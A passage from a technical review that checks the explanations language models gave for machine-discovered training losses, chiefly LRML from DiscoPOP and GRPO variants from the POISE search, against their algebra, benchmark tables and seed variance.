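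The researchers did not publish a record of ρ during the first updates, so this account of how training recovers is partly a guess. All pairs share the same parameters, and each update changes ρ by a different amount for each pair, so the values soon spread out. Once most of them lie outside the range from −2.37 to 1.44, the downward slopes there outweigh the upward slope inside it, and the loss begins to favour the preferred answers overall. Some pairs may remain stuck near −2.37, where the model still ranks them wrongly, because any pair below 1.44 drifts there when taken alone.

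One result in the paper fits this account. When Lu and colleagues plotted training statistics for DPO, the hinge loss, PADLL and LRML, LRML had the lowest accuracy (the share of pairs the trained model ranks correctly). They cite this as a sign that accuracy does not predict MT-Bench scores and do not connect it with the shape of the loss.

The DiscoPOP paper describes a non-convex segment, where the curve does not bend upwards throughout, and expresses surprise at "negative gradients" at ρ = 0. A negative slope there would be normal, since DPO has one, but the slope in the code is positive, which is surprising. The paper suggests that the segment might help by introducing a curriculum or some randomness, but it does not test either idea. A curriculum normally presents easy examples before hard ones, but every pair has the same ρ at the start of training, so LRML initially treats easy and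 hard pairs alike.

### Which differences get more emphasis

Lu and colleagues also write that the mixture's exponential term dominates where the model favours the preferred answer, and that this "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". The slopes can be used to check this claim. The table includes CELL (combined exponential and logistic loss), another of the seven, which mixes the same two losses in equal parts at every value of ρ.

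| ρ | DPO | Exponential | CELL | LRML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −0.044 | −0.369 | −0.207 | −0.044 |
| −5 | −0.028 | −0.064 | −0.046 | −0.025 |
| 0 | −0.025 | −0.050 | −0.038 | +0.039 |
| 5 | −0.022 | −0.039 | −0.030 | −0.037 |
| 20 | −0.013 | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| 60 | −0.0024 | −0.0025 | −0.0024 | −0.0025 |

At ρ = 5, where βρ is 0.25, LRML is 1.7 times as steep as DPO. At ρ = 60, where βρ is 3, it is only 5% steeper. The gap narrows because the exponential slope is always 1 + exp(−βρ) times the logistic slope, a factor that shrinks from 2 at ρ = 0 towards 1 as ρ grows. LRML's slope at ρ = 60 is also about one-fifteenth of its slope at ρ = 5. So the explanation has the direction wrong. When ρ is positive, the exponential term adds the most emphasis to pairs that the model only just ranks correctly, and almost none to pairs with a large difference.

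For pairs that the model ranks wrongly, the paper says only that the logistic loss "can handle moderate differences well". This is vague, but using the logistic loss for these pairs has a large effect, as the row for ρ = −40 shows.

The table suggests another explanation for LRML's good results. Outside the upward stretch, LRML gives wrongly ranked pairs roughly the weight they have in DPO and gives narrowly correct pairs almost twice that weight. PADLL and the human-designed FocalPO also give relatively less weight to wrongly ranked pairs. LRML and PADLL both scored above both DPO models in all four AlpacaEval comparisons, with and without the correction for length. If this weighting is what helps, then GPT-4 and the researchers both missed it in their explanations, and the non-convex segment may be a side effect. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

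### What CELL shows about the mixing weight

CELL is LRML without the changing weight, so comparing the two is the closest thing to an ablation in the published results.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Wins against GPT-4 (%) | Same, length-corrected | Wins against the starting model (%) | Same, length-corrected | Wins against human-preferred summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 78.7 | 63.3 | 88.3 |
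| DPO, Hugging Face's model | 7.810 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 75.8 | 59.9 | – |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 71.8 | 57.5 | 86.3 |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 79.3 | 65.2 | 87.6 |

The two losses are about 1.5 points apart on MT-Bench, out of a total of nearly 1,270 points. MT-Bench guided the search, and the modulation contributed nothing by that measure. On AlpacaEval, LRML's win rate was higher than the other loss's by 2.9 percentage points against GPT-4 and by 7.5 against the starting model.

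Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the larger of these gaps. Lu and colleagues report standard errors, and if the two models' errors are independent, the gap of 2.9 is about twice its standard error and the gap of 7.5 about four times. But these errors describe only variation between instructions. *AlphaPO* (2025), which tests another preference loss, reports a similar AlpacaEval spread and labels it as variation over instructions. Retraining with the same loss and a different seed adds further variation, which Lu and colleagues could not measure because they had one run per loss.

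The two DPO models, which differ by 0.8 points against GPT-4 and 3.0 against the starting model, give a rough idea of its size. The gaps between LRML and CELL are 2.5 to 4 times as large, which suggests the difference is real. The comparison is less clear with the length correction, where LRML and CELL differ by 2.5 points against GPT-4 and the two DPO models by 1.9. LRML also leads Hugging Face's DPO model by less than 0.1 points on that measure. The paper's headline improvement over DPO, from 11.2% to 13.2%, uses the uncorrected win rate and the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves.

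The researchers chose LRML from seven candidates partly for its AlpacaEval results, so AlpacaEval was no longer a fully independent test of it.

A real difference would still not show that the stated reasons are right. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025), which proposes a weighting strategy for DPO, also tests DPO with random weights as a control. In one of four settings, the random weights lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than nine points, a much larger change than the one from CELL to LRML. Random weights may actually be harmful, but nobody had a theory of why those particular weights should matter.

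The comparison with CELL also mixes several changes. Letting the weight vary makes three differences to the loss:

- It removes the steep exponential slope from badly ranked pairs. At ρ = −40, CELL is nearly five times as steep as LRML.
- It gives correctly ranked pairs the full exponential slope instead of an average of the two.
- It creates the upward stretch around zero.

Any of these could account for the gap, but a small edit to the code would test the upward stretch separately from the other two. Subtracting 0.307 from the exponential part makes the two curves meet at ρ = 0 and removes the upward stretch. The slope at zero becomes −0.0375, and the slopes further out hardly change. The non-convex segment would be unnecessary if this version did as well as LRML over several seeds, but would deserve the attention it has received if this version did clearly worse.

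CELL does count against Lu and colleagues' suggestion that an optimal loss may need to blend logistic and exponential losses. CELL is such a blend, but it scored below both DPO models in all four AlpacaEval comparisons, so blending the two is evidently not enough by itself.

### The noisy-label hypothesis

An appendix to the paper offers one more explanation, that the local minimum could catch noisy or incorrect data points. This is the only explanation of LRML's non-convex shape that Lu and colleagues support with measurements. They used their experiment on IMDb film reviews, in which the small model GPT-2 learned from preference pairs to write positive reviews. A separate sentiment model had scored each review, and the researchers used the difference between the two scores in a pair to measure how easy the reviews were to tell apart.

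Only 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the local minimum and the local maximum. The scores within these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that these pairs are probably harder to label correctly, and they count this as support for the hypothesis.

The paper breaks the results down further:

| Range | Share of pairs | Mean difference in score, as printed |
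|---|---|---|
| Below the local minimum | 6.22% | 4.086 |
| Between minimum and maximum | 1.35% | 0.981 |
| Above the local maximum | 92.43% | 1.141 |
| All pairs | 100% | 3.861 |

These numbers do not fit together. The overall mean should be the average of the three groups, weighted by their shares, but

0.0622 × 4.086 + 0.0135 × 0.981 + 0.9243 × 1.141 = 1.32.

If 4.086 and 1.141 change places, the sum comes out right:

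0.0622 × 1.141 + 0.0135 × 0.981 + 0.9243 × 4.086 = 3.861.

Swapping the two percentages would give the same total, but it would mean that the trained model misranked more than 92% of its own training pairs, so it is much more likely that the means are in the wrong rows.

Exchanging the means changes the result. The mean difference is then 4.09 for pairs that the model clearly ranks correctly, 0.98 for pairs in the supposed trap, and 1.14 for pairs that the model clearly ranks wrongly. Close pairs are therefore common wherever the model fails to rank a pair correctly, not just in the non-convex segment. The gap between 0.98 and 1.14 is only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 4.29%.

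A model trained with DPO would probably show much the same pattern. Any preference loss teaches a model to separate an enthusiastic review from a hostile one more easily than two lukewarm reviews, so the lukewarm pairs tend to have ρ near or below zero. The obvious control is the same table for a DPO model, which Lu and colleagues do not report. For the hypothesis to hold, LRML would have to keep more of the close pairs near zero than DPO does.

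The test has other problems. The local minimum attracts every pair below 1.44, including those far to its left, so the group that LRML might be catching is 7.57% of the data rather than 1.35%. The mean difference in this larger group is 1.11, still far below 4.09, so this correction doesn't weaken the hypothesis. But a small difference in sentiment only makes a pair hard to judge and doesn't show that its label is wrong. All pairs also start training in the non-convex segment, whatever the quality of their labels.

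It is also somewhat unclear which pairs the researchers counted. The paper labels the range as values of βρ, but −2.37 and 1.44 are the turning points in ρ when β is 0.05. If the researchers sorted the pairs by βρ, their middle group covers ρ from −47 to 29, twenty times too wide.

A proper test would add a known amount of label noise. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) did this for a range of other losses. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn from preference pairs to walk without using one of its legs, and the researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of loss and dataset. When they reversed 30% of the labels, the average reward with DPO fell from 3,528 to 1,519. An evolutionary search, which involved no language model and so produced no rationale, found a loss that reached 3,417 with the same amount of noise. On pairs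 the agent ranks wrongly, this loss mostly trains it to imitate the preferred behaviour and gives the comparison little influence, while on correctly ranked pairs the comparison's influence grows with the margin.

LRML doesn't have that shape. It is flat only near its two turning points, and far below zero it is as steep as DPO, so a strongly contradicted label has as much influence as it does in DPO. The comparison is imperfect, because imitating the preferred behaviour also made several other losses more robust to noise. Losses with this kind of learned shape also did poorly when Alfano and colleagues tried them on language models. Even so, the robot experiments suggest that a loss meant to resist wrong labels should flatten out for badly ranked pairs.

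### The correction for β

DPO first multiplies ρ by β. GPT-4 omitted this scaling from LRML's mixing weight, which depends on ρ alone. Lu and colleagues found similar omissions in four of the other six losses, and warned that changing β changes the shape of such a loss and might make training fail. The search used only β = 0.05, so the problem could not appear there.

For the film reviews, the researchers wanted to try values of β from 0.01 to 5. They therefore replaced ρ in the mixing weight with βρ/τ, where τ is fixed at 0.05. At β = 0.05 this changes nothing. At other values it moves the stretch in which the loss slopes the wrong way:

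| β | Upward stretch in GPT-4's code | Upward stretch in the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ρ from −4.1 to 3.4 | ρ from −11.9 to 7.2 |
| 0.05 | ρ from −2.4 to 1.4 | ρ from −2.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.1 | ρ from −1.2 to 0.1 | ρ from −1.2 to 0.7 |
| 2.5 | None | ρ from −0.05 to 0.03 |

In GPT-4's version, the first training update favours the rejected answer only if β is below about 0.10. The corrected version has this odd behaviour at every β, because it keeps the shape of the loss constant, as intended, so the slope at zero is always +0.78β. One clear benefit of the correction is that it avoids the steep exponential slope that GPT-4's version brings back for badly ranked pairs when β is above 1.

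With β between 0.025 and 0.1, models trained with the corrected loss earned higher rewards than DPO models and stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers averaged these results over ten sets of generated reviews, which reduces the noise from sampling text but not from training.

Training with LRML broke down at β = 0.01 and below, and at 2.5 and above. Lu and colleagues think the likely reason is that the search used only β = 0.05. That explains why nobody had noticed the problem, but not what went wrong in training. For the low values, they also suggest, more specifically, that training got stuck in the local minimum on the left, and the algebra supports this. At β = 0.01, a pair has to get from 0 to 7.2 before the loss starts to push it towards the preferred answer, compared with 1.4 at β = 0.05. The trained model wrote mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. The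 rejected answers contain negative reviews, so one would expect this result if the loss first pushed the model towards those answers and it stayed there.

This failure is the best evidence that the upward stretch affects training at all, and the effect was harmful. GPT-4's omission of β can't explain the failure, because the film-review experiments used the corrected code, according to the paper's appendix. In GPT-4's original version, the distance to cross at β = 0.01 would have been 3.4 instead of 7.2.

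At the high values of β, the researchers saw a sharp spike in the loss, after which the model produced invalid numbers. They suspect a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss and suggest clipping gradients, which means scaling down any that are too large. The code contains another possible cause. In the number formats commonly used for training, exp(−βρ) becomes infinite once βρ falls below about −89. By then the mixing weight has been rounded to exactly zero, and the program multiplies zero by infinity, which gives an invalid number. At β = 2.5 this happens when ρ is about −35, which a short review could reach after a bad update, but at β = 0.05 it would require a ρ of about −1,800, which is hardly possible. If this is the cause, clipping would not work, because it can't repair an invalid number. An experimenter could check for this by logging the smallest value of βρ just before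 the spike.

### Evidence since 2024

No later study appears to have retrained LRML and DPO side by side with several seeds, but the loss has become easy to use through Hugging Face. Its implementation lists τ as a separate setting, with defaults of 0.05 for τ and 0.1 for β. With these values, the corrected formula slopes the wrong way between −1.2 and 0.7. The documentation describes LRML as outperforming other losses on film reviews, summaries and AlpacaEval, but the paper's results for summaries don't support this. Against the summaries that people had preferred, DPO won 88.3% of comparisons and LRML 87.6%, and DPO was also about a point ahead after the correction for length.

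Research on other losses suggests that LRML's advantage would shrink in a fairer comparison. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) compared DPO, a length-normalized version of DPO and SimPO over many settings. The three performed similarly at their best settings but differed in how their performance changed away from those settings. Lu and colleagues compared all their losses on AlpacaEval at β = 0.05, the value at which the search had selected LRML, and did not look for the best β for DPO.

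A small experiment in *DPO Unchained* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent test of non-convexity. It makes the exponential loss non-convex by replacing the part for badly ranked pairs with a curve whose slope shrinks towards zero as the ranking gets worse. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two training runs per loss, the results on AlpacaEval suggested that non-convexity can help. But these losses never slope upwards, and at the start of training they push the model towards the preferred answer. Their non-convexity reduces the influence of badly ranked pairs, so the result supports the idea that such pairs should count for less. The experiment did not test the reversed push at the start of LRML's training.

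## Gemini's explanations of its GRPO variants in POISE

In DiscoPOP, GPT-4 received only each loss's score after a model was trained with it. The POISE search, published in March 2026, gave Gemini 3 Pro training curves, results on six benchmarks and a growing archive of written diagnoses. Gemini proposed variants of GRPO, coded them, and explained afterwards why each had done well or badly. The system included these explanations in later prompts, so a mistaken diagnosis could misdirect proposals for several generations.

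The best of 63 variants raised a weighted benchmark score from 47.8 to 52.5. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, the number of solved problems rose from 8 to 13 of 30 (26.7% to 43.3%). *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* highlights two mechanisms, "analytic-variance scaling" and "validity masking". Analytic-variance scaling is the scaling that GRPO already had. Validity masking repairs a real flaw, but Gemini introduced it together with several other changes, and the researchers did not test the changes separately.

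### How a diagnosis enters the search

The archive holds the proposal, code, training curves, scores and Gemini's diagnosis for every algorithm tried so far. In each round, a selection rule picks three algorithms as parents, favouring both those that might lead to strong descendants and those that already score well. Gemini reads a parent's diagnosis along with other entries and published research, then drafts several changes. A screening step keeps the most promising one. Once the code matches the proposal, the system trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on 5,000 problems with groups of eight answers. Gemini then compares the results with the parent's and writes the next diagnosis.

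On AIME24, AIME25 and AMC (another competition), the trained model gets 32 attempts at each problem, and one correct answer is enough (pass@32). On MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, it gets one attempt at each problem. Each AIME set has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score and each of the other four benchmarks has a weight of 0.15, so one AIME problem is worth 0.67 points (calculated for this reference, like the other worked figures below). The five extra problems that the best variant solved on AIME25 account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points it gained.

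The paper summarizes Gemini's diagnoses instead of printing them in full, so some of the wording may be the researchers'. It gives formulas but no code, so readers can check only the algebra. The table shows the successive variants that led to the best one.

| Algorithm | Main changes from its parent | Weighted score | AIME24 solved | AIME25 solved | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 47.8 | 15 | 8 | 72.4 |
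| RF-GRPO | Damped advantages, graded format rewards, stronger pull to the reference model when all answers fail | 48.1 | 15 | 10 | 71.2 |
| BN-GRPO | Scaling by the whole batch, separate drift and entropy terms in the loss | 44.2 | 12 | 8 | 72.4 |
| AV-GRPO | "Analytic-variance scaling", stricter format penalty, lower entropy coefficient | 50.9 | 17 | 11 | 71.0 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | "Validity masking", smoothing, length adjustment, adaptive entropy control | 52.5 | 16 | 13 | 73.6 |

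### Analytic-variance scaling

After BN-GRPO's poor result, the diagnosis was that its scaling had weakened the signal from rare successes on hard problems. AV-GRPO was meant to restore that signal. It divides each answer's deviation from the group's mean reward by

σ_analytic = √(mean(r²) − mean(r)²),

or by a fixed floor σ_min if that is larger. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, √(mean((r − m)²)), where m is the mean reward. Multiplying out the square gives

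mean((r − m)²) = mean(r²) − 2m·mean(r) + m² = mean(r²) − m².

The two expressions are equal for any set of rewards. In a group of eight answers with one correct and rewards of 0 and 1, the mean of r and the mean of r² are both 1/8, so σ_analytic = √(1/8 − 1/64) = 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is then 2.65, as in GRPO. The word "analytic" suggests that the variance is known from theory, but the formula estimates it from the same eight rewards that GRPO uses.

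According to the paper, AV-GRPO's scaling lets rarer successes produce stronger updates. This is true, but it was already true of GRPO. Mroueh (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as p, the share of correct answers, falls.

AV-GRPO does differ from its parent, BN-GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but divides by one number for the whole batch. Under BN-GRPO, a lone success in a group of eight counts 1.75 times as much as a success on an evenly split question, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO and AV-GRPO. If p is the question's success rate, the total push from a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with GRPO's scaling, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives, and to p(1 − p) with one divisor for the batch. A question with one success in eight therefore gets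 66% of the push of an evenly split question under GRPO and AV-GRPO, but only 44% under BN-GRPO.

Such questions can be common. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) reports a training run with eight answers per question. At the seven steps it lists, exactly one of the eight answers was correct for 51 to 89 of 512 questions. The scaling could therefore explain part of the rise from BN-GRPO's 44.2 to AV-GRPO's 50.9.

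Analytic-variance scaling cannot explain AV-GRPO's 3.1-point lead over GRPO, because both algorithms have it. The lead could come from AV-GRPO's strict format penalty, its entropy coefficient (lower than BN-GRPO's), the floor, or other features it may have kept from its ancestors. It could also be chance, since the five extra AIME problems are worth 3.3 points and the other four benchmarks together fell slightly. The paper's appendix attributes the gain to a small set of coordinated changes rather than one isolated substitution. However, its abstract names analytic-variance scaling as one of the improved mechanisms the search discovered, and Scripps AI Enablement repeats this in a summary of the work.

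The two scalings could differ slightly because some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes a standard deviation. If the GRPO baseline did this, AV-GRPO's advantages were 7% larger in every group, and a constant factor like that has little effect under common optimizers.

The floor on the standard deviation, σ_min, deserves more attention than the new formula. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one is also badly formatted, which lowers its reward by 0.2. The standard deviation is then only 0.066, and dividing by it gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −2.65. This small format error moves the model as strongly as a single correct answer among eight would. The diagnosis that led to BN-GRPO describes this problem correctly. A floor of 0.3 would shrink −2.65 to −0.58. It would leave the single correct answer's advantage at 2.65, because a group of eight with both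 0 and 1 rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.331. The floor might therefore have solved a problem that batch scaling was meant to solve. Its effect depends on σ_min and the format penalty, and the paper gives neither number.

### Validity masking

The diagnosis of AV-GRPO was that badly formatted answers lower a group's mean reward, so a well-formatted wrong answer can score above the mean and receive a positive advantage. The arithmetic supports this. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one, a group with six wrong and two badly formatted answers has a mean of −0.25. Each of the six wrong answers gets an advantage of +0.58, so training makes them more probable. AV-GRPO's format penalty would have made this worse, since the effect grows with the reward gap between a wrong answer and a badly formatted one.

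VM-AV-GRPO fixes the flaw by computing the mean and standard deviation from well-formatted ("valid") answers only and giving the others a fixed negative advantage. But the paper doesn't report how often AV-GRPO had rewarded wrong answers, so the flaw could have been frequent or rare. VM-AV-GRPO also controls entropy adaptively, adjusts advantages for length, and smooths the mean:

μ_valid = (sum of valid rewards + α) / (number of valid answers + α + β).

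Here β is a second smoothing constant, unrelated to the β of preference losses. The standard deviation becomes √(μ_valid(1 − μ_valid)), again with a floor. The paper describes the smoothing as Bayesian but doesn't discuss its large effect on the advantages. The table shows this effect for eight valid answers, before any length adjustment. It uses α = β = 1, chosen here for illustration, and assumes the floor is too low to change the results.

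| Correct answers in the group | Answer | GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | Wrong | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 of 8 | Correct | +2.65 | +2.00 |
| 1 of 8 | Wrong | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 4 of 8 | Correct | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | Correct | 0 | +0.33 |

Smoothing weakens the advantage of a lone success whenever α and β are equal. If the paper's explanation of AV-GRPO were complete, this step should have lowered the score, but the score rose to 52.5. Smoothing would strengthen lone successes if β were more than seven times α, so the printed formula alone isn't enough to determine whether the result contradicts the explanation.

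Smoothing also makes the loss count groups in which every answer is wrong, whereas GRPO ignores them. In another branch of the search, Gemini had tried equal penalties for such groups and then judged them harmful. The best variant's smoothed mean brings back similar penalties.

VM-AV-GRPO's length adjustment divides negative advantages by an answer's relative length, so a wrong answer twice as long as the average gets half the penalty. One of the rules the paper draws from the whole search warns against tying penalties for failure to length when successes are scarce, because this can favour short, uninformative answers. VM-AV-GRPO does tie them together, but in a way that favours long answers. The rule may be sound for adjustments that favour short answers, but as worded it conflicts with the search's best result.

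### Gains that depend on 32 attempts

VM-AV-GRPO scored 3.3, 16.7 and 3.6 percentage points higher than GRPO on the three benchmarks that allow 32 attempts. On the three that allow only one, its scores differed from GRPO's by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this pattern, because OlympiadBench, one of the single-attempt benchmarks, is also difficult.

Thirty-two attempts help most if they differ. How much they differ depends on the model's entropy, which is how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. VM-AV-GRPO controls entropy adaptively, AV-GRPO changes the entropy coefficient, and the paper's plots show steadier entropy in the stronger variants. Much of the gain might therefore come from entropy control rather than from better use of rare successes.

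SA-GRPO, a failed variant that divides advantages by a fixed number, gives similar evidence. It scored only 34.5 overall, but it answered 73.2% of MATH-500 correctly in one attempt, slightly more than GRPO. With 32 attempts, it solved 54.2% of AMC and 6 AIME24 problems, while GRPO solved 84.3% and 15. Its ability to solve a problem in one attempt was apparently intact, but extra attempts helped it much less than they helped GRPO. Its samples may have been too similar, or so random that most were wrong.

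BN-GRPO shows a weaker version of this. It matched GRPO on MATH-500 but scored 7.2 points lower on AMC and solved three fewer AIME24 problems. BN-GRPO added an entropy term to the loss, and AV-GRPO lowered that term's coefficient, which may explain part of the recovery that the diagnosis attributed to scaling. Training GRPO with only VM-AV-GRPO's entropy control added would test this explanation.

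### The collapse of DCBE-GRPO

In a separate branch, the researchers asked for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. Four of ten variants did both. DACE-GRPO was the best of them, with a weighted score of 51.7 and answers 29% shorter than GRPO's. DCBE-GRPO's score fell to 27.8, and its answers became 33% longer.

DCBE-GRPO adds a length term to the advantage of each correct answer:

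λ · (share correct)² · (μ_L − L)/μ_L,

where L is the answer's length, μ_L the average length of the correct answers in the group, and λ a constant. Among the correct answers these terms add up to zero, with a bonus for short answers and a penalty for long ones. When only one answer is correct, L equals μ_L and the term vanishes. When half are correct, the squared share cuts it to a quarter. The term is therefore weakest on the hardest questions and always favours shorter answers, which makes it an unlikely cause of longer ones.

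The paper reaches a similar conclusion, noting that the implemented version also had a dynamic entropy controller and that the length term alone does not explain the failure. It is more careful here than in most of its explanations of successful variants, where it usually names a mechanism for the gain.

Another variant, CAG-GRPO, makes it even less likely that the length term caused the problem in DCBE-GRPO. CAG-GRPO has nearly the same term, with the same squared share, but removes the bonus for answers shorter than average. It scored 49.5 and shortened answers by 15%. The stated reason for removing the bonus was to stop answers from becoming too short, which was not the problem in DCBE-GRPO.

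Judging by the scores, the entropy controller may well have hurt DCBE-GRPO. The variant lost 7 points on MATH-500 but 39 on AMC, and with 32 attempts it solved 10.0% of AIME24, 6.7% of AIME25 and 45.8% of AMC. Another model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base did at least as well on all three benchmarks with a single attempt, scoring 16.0%, 6.7% and 52.5% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Entropy control isn't necessarily harmful, since DACE-GRPO also steered entropy towards a target and did well. The POISE paper plots entropy in this branch only for successful variants, so readers can't see whether DCBE-GRPO's became too low or too high.

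### How much chance could contribute

The paper's benchmark results are held-out, as it says, in the sense that the model did not train on those problems. But the search also used the weighted score to choose parents, and the paper reports the same score for the winner. This favours lucky results, as in any search that keeps its best candidate.

A rough estimate of the luck is possible. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, all 32 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)³². The variance of the outcome, solved or not, is then

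(1 − p)³² − (1 − p)⁶⁴,

which is also the expected gain from allowing 64 attempts instead of 32. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports that gain for a larger model of the same family, trained with GRPO. Over three training seeds it was 3.3, 4.1 and 3.5 percentage points on AIME problems. For a set of 30 problems, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about one problem.

If the smaller model behaves similarly, random variation in sampling on the two AIME sets gives the weighted score a standard deviation of about 1 point. The score of the best of 63 equally good variants would then be about 2.3 points too high, which is half of the reported gain. This overestimate would be smaller if the variants really differ, and larger once randomness in training and on the other benchmarks is included. Training randomness had little effect in that study, where GRPO's expected pass@32 ranged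 only from 32.3% to 32.8% across the seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

But POISE's own results suggest more noise than that. DSV-GRPO solved four fewer AIME24 problems than GRPO but four more AIME25 problems. More than half of the 63 variants beat GRPO on AIME25, including many with a lower weighted score. Perhaps they shared some useful change, but GRPO's single run may also have been unlucky. If GRPO normally solves 10 AIME25 problems instead of 8, the winner's lead shrinks from five problems to three.

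Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on sets as small as AIME. Retraining takes far more computation than repeating an evaluation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, each algorithm needs 16 seeds to confirm a 5-point gain and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain. An average over six benchmarks should have a smaller standard deviation and need fewer seeds, but POISE compares algorithms using one reported result for each.

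The choice of model also makes POISE's results harder to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The effect largely vanished on AIME 2025, so it probably doesn't explain POISE's main gain. Still, a higher score from this family of models is weak evidence that a new algorithm extracts more information from its rewards.

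### When a diagnosis becomes a premise

The POISE paper calls its explanations hypotheses and notes that the cost of training limited the number of controlled follow-up experiments. However, the search added a diagnosis to its archive after one result, and later proposals could start from that diagnosis as though it were established.

In the line that led to VM-AV-GRPO, this brought the search back to the scaling it started with. The first diagnosis was that when few answers succeed, GRPO's small standard deviation makes advantages too large and causes shocks. RF-GRPO therefore damped them, and BN-GRPO replaced the group's standard deviation with the batch's. When the score fell, the new diagnosis was that rare successes now counted too little. AV-GRPO then went back to the group's standard deviation under a new name, and the paper labels this step a breakthrough. The paper's account of the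 lineage doesn't mention the return to the original scaling.

BN-GRPO's low score was weak support for the diagnosis that followed. The variant had changed more than its scaling, and *Part I* (2025) found similar scaling better than GRPO's, while *Magistral* (2025) found it about equally good. AV-GRPO's higher score also supported the diagnosis only weakly. An algorithm with an unusually low score has probably had some bad luck, so its successor would tend to score higher even if the diagnosis were wrong. The POISE paper reports that in 27 of the 33 cases where a parent scoring below GRPO was selected, a descendant eventually scored above GRPO. It treats this as a reason to keep weak parents, but acknowledges that the evidence is retrospective. The count also considers only each parent's best descendant, so some of those descendants would have scored higher by luck alone.

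In the branch that dealt with groups of only wrong answers, a doubtful diagnosis led to a lower score. FA-GRPO gave well-formatted wrong answers in such groups an advantage of −0.5 and badly formatted ones −2.0. It scored 49.9, the fifth-best result among the variants, yet the paper presents it as a failure that offers lessons. The diagnosis was a mismatch in scale between these penalties and normalized advantages. But both penalties lie well within the range of ordinary GRPO advantages, which reach ±2.65 in a group of eight. They do differ from normalized advantages in that they don't average to zero within a group.

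In the diagnosis, equal penalties are also called "directionless repulsion". This is correct for a question the model never solves, because penalizing every sampled answer equally has no effect on average and only adds noise. But when the model sometimes solves a question, lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones, so the penalty has a useful direction. Both statements ignore clipping and differences in answer length.

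Following this diagnosis, DFR-GRPO ranks wrong answers by token entropy, on the theory that some failures are more informative than others. The paper doesn't test whether entropy identifies the informative ones. DFR-GRPO improved on AMC, MATH-500 and Minerva but solved two fewer AIME24 problems and one fewer AIME25 problem, and its weighted score fell to 49.0. The paper acknowledges these losses but still uses the case to support a general principle about separating signals, even though a single change in score is weak evidence for either version.

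These records have one advantage over DiscoPOP's. The system puts the parent's diagnosis into the prompt, so researchers know that Gemini had it when it wrote the next proposal. The POISE paper reports no test in which a different diagnosis was swapped in, so we don't know whether the diagnosis changed the proposal or how accurately the diagnoses describe Gemini's own reasons.

Other systems address parts of the problem. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for reinforcement learning algorithms by changing one component at a time and then combining the successful changes. It also feeds short written insights into later prompts, and some of these are better supported because the system has tested components individually. It trains its finalists with three seeds, but even that can be too few, as the same program earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on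 one simulated robot task.

Better records could also help. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a prompt for summarizing successful attempts requires the model to cite what happened next as evidence that each key decision was necessary, although a single attempt can't really show that. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents record their hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, and tries it on materials science. With such a protocol, POISE's archive could have marked the diagnosis of BN-GRPO as untested when Gemini read it.

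Because AV-GRPO uses the same scaling as GRPO, researchers could have tested its explanation by adding the strict format penalty, the entropy settings and the floor to GRPO one at a time. Training these three versions, GRPO and the complete AV-GRPO with five seeds each would have taken 25 runs, compared with the 64 algorithms that the search trained.

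## Explanations attached to reinforcement learning losses for control tasks

Researchers have long tested reinforcement learning on control tasks such as simulated robots and simple video games. Training on these tasks takes little enough compute to repeat with several seeds, which was not practical in POISE. Language models have proposed losses and whole training rules for these tasks, and the published formulas are detailed enough to check against the explanations.

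### Five ways to discover an algorithm

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of discovering components of reinforcement learning algorithms. Black-box learning replaces the component with a neural network and adjusts that network automatically, usually with an evolutionary method. Two other methods train a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first. Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that imitates the first network.

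The fifth method is to ask a language model. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to run searches modelled on DiscoPOP, each starting from a known algorithm and its score.

One of the components was PPO's drift function, which discourages large changes to the policy (the network that chooses actions). The researchers ran one search on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and one on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They then tested the best functions they found on these and other tasks, using 16 random seeds. o3-mini's drift functions performed clearly worse than the others on the tasks used in the search, but best on new tasks.

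### Drift functions and their three conditions

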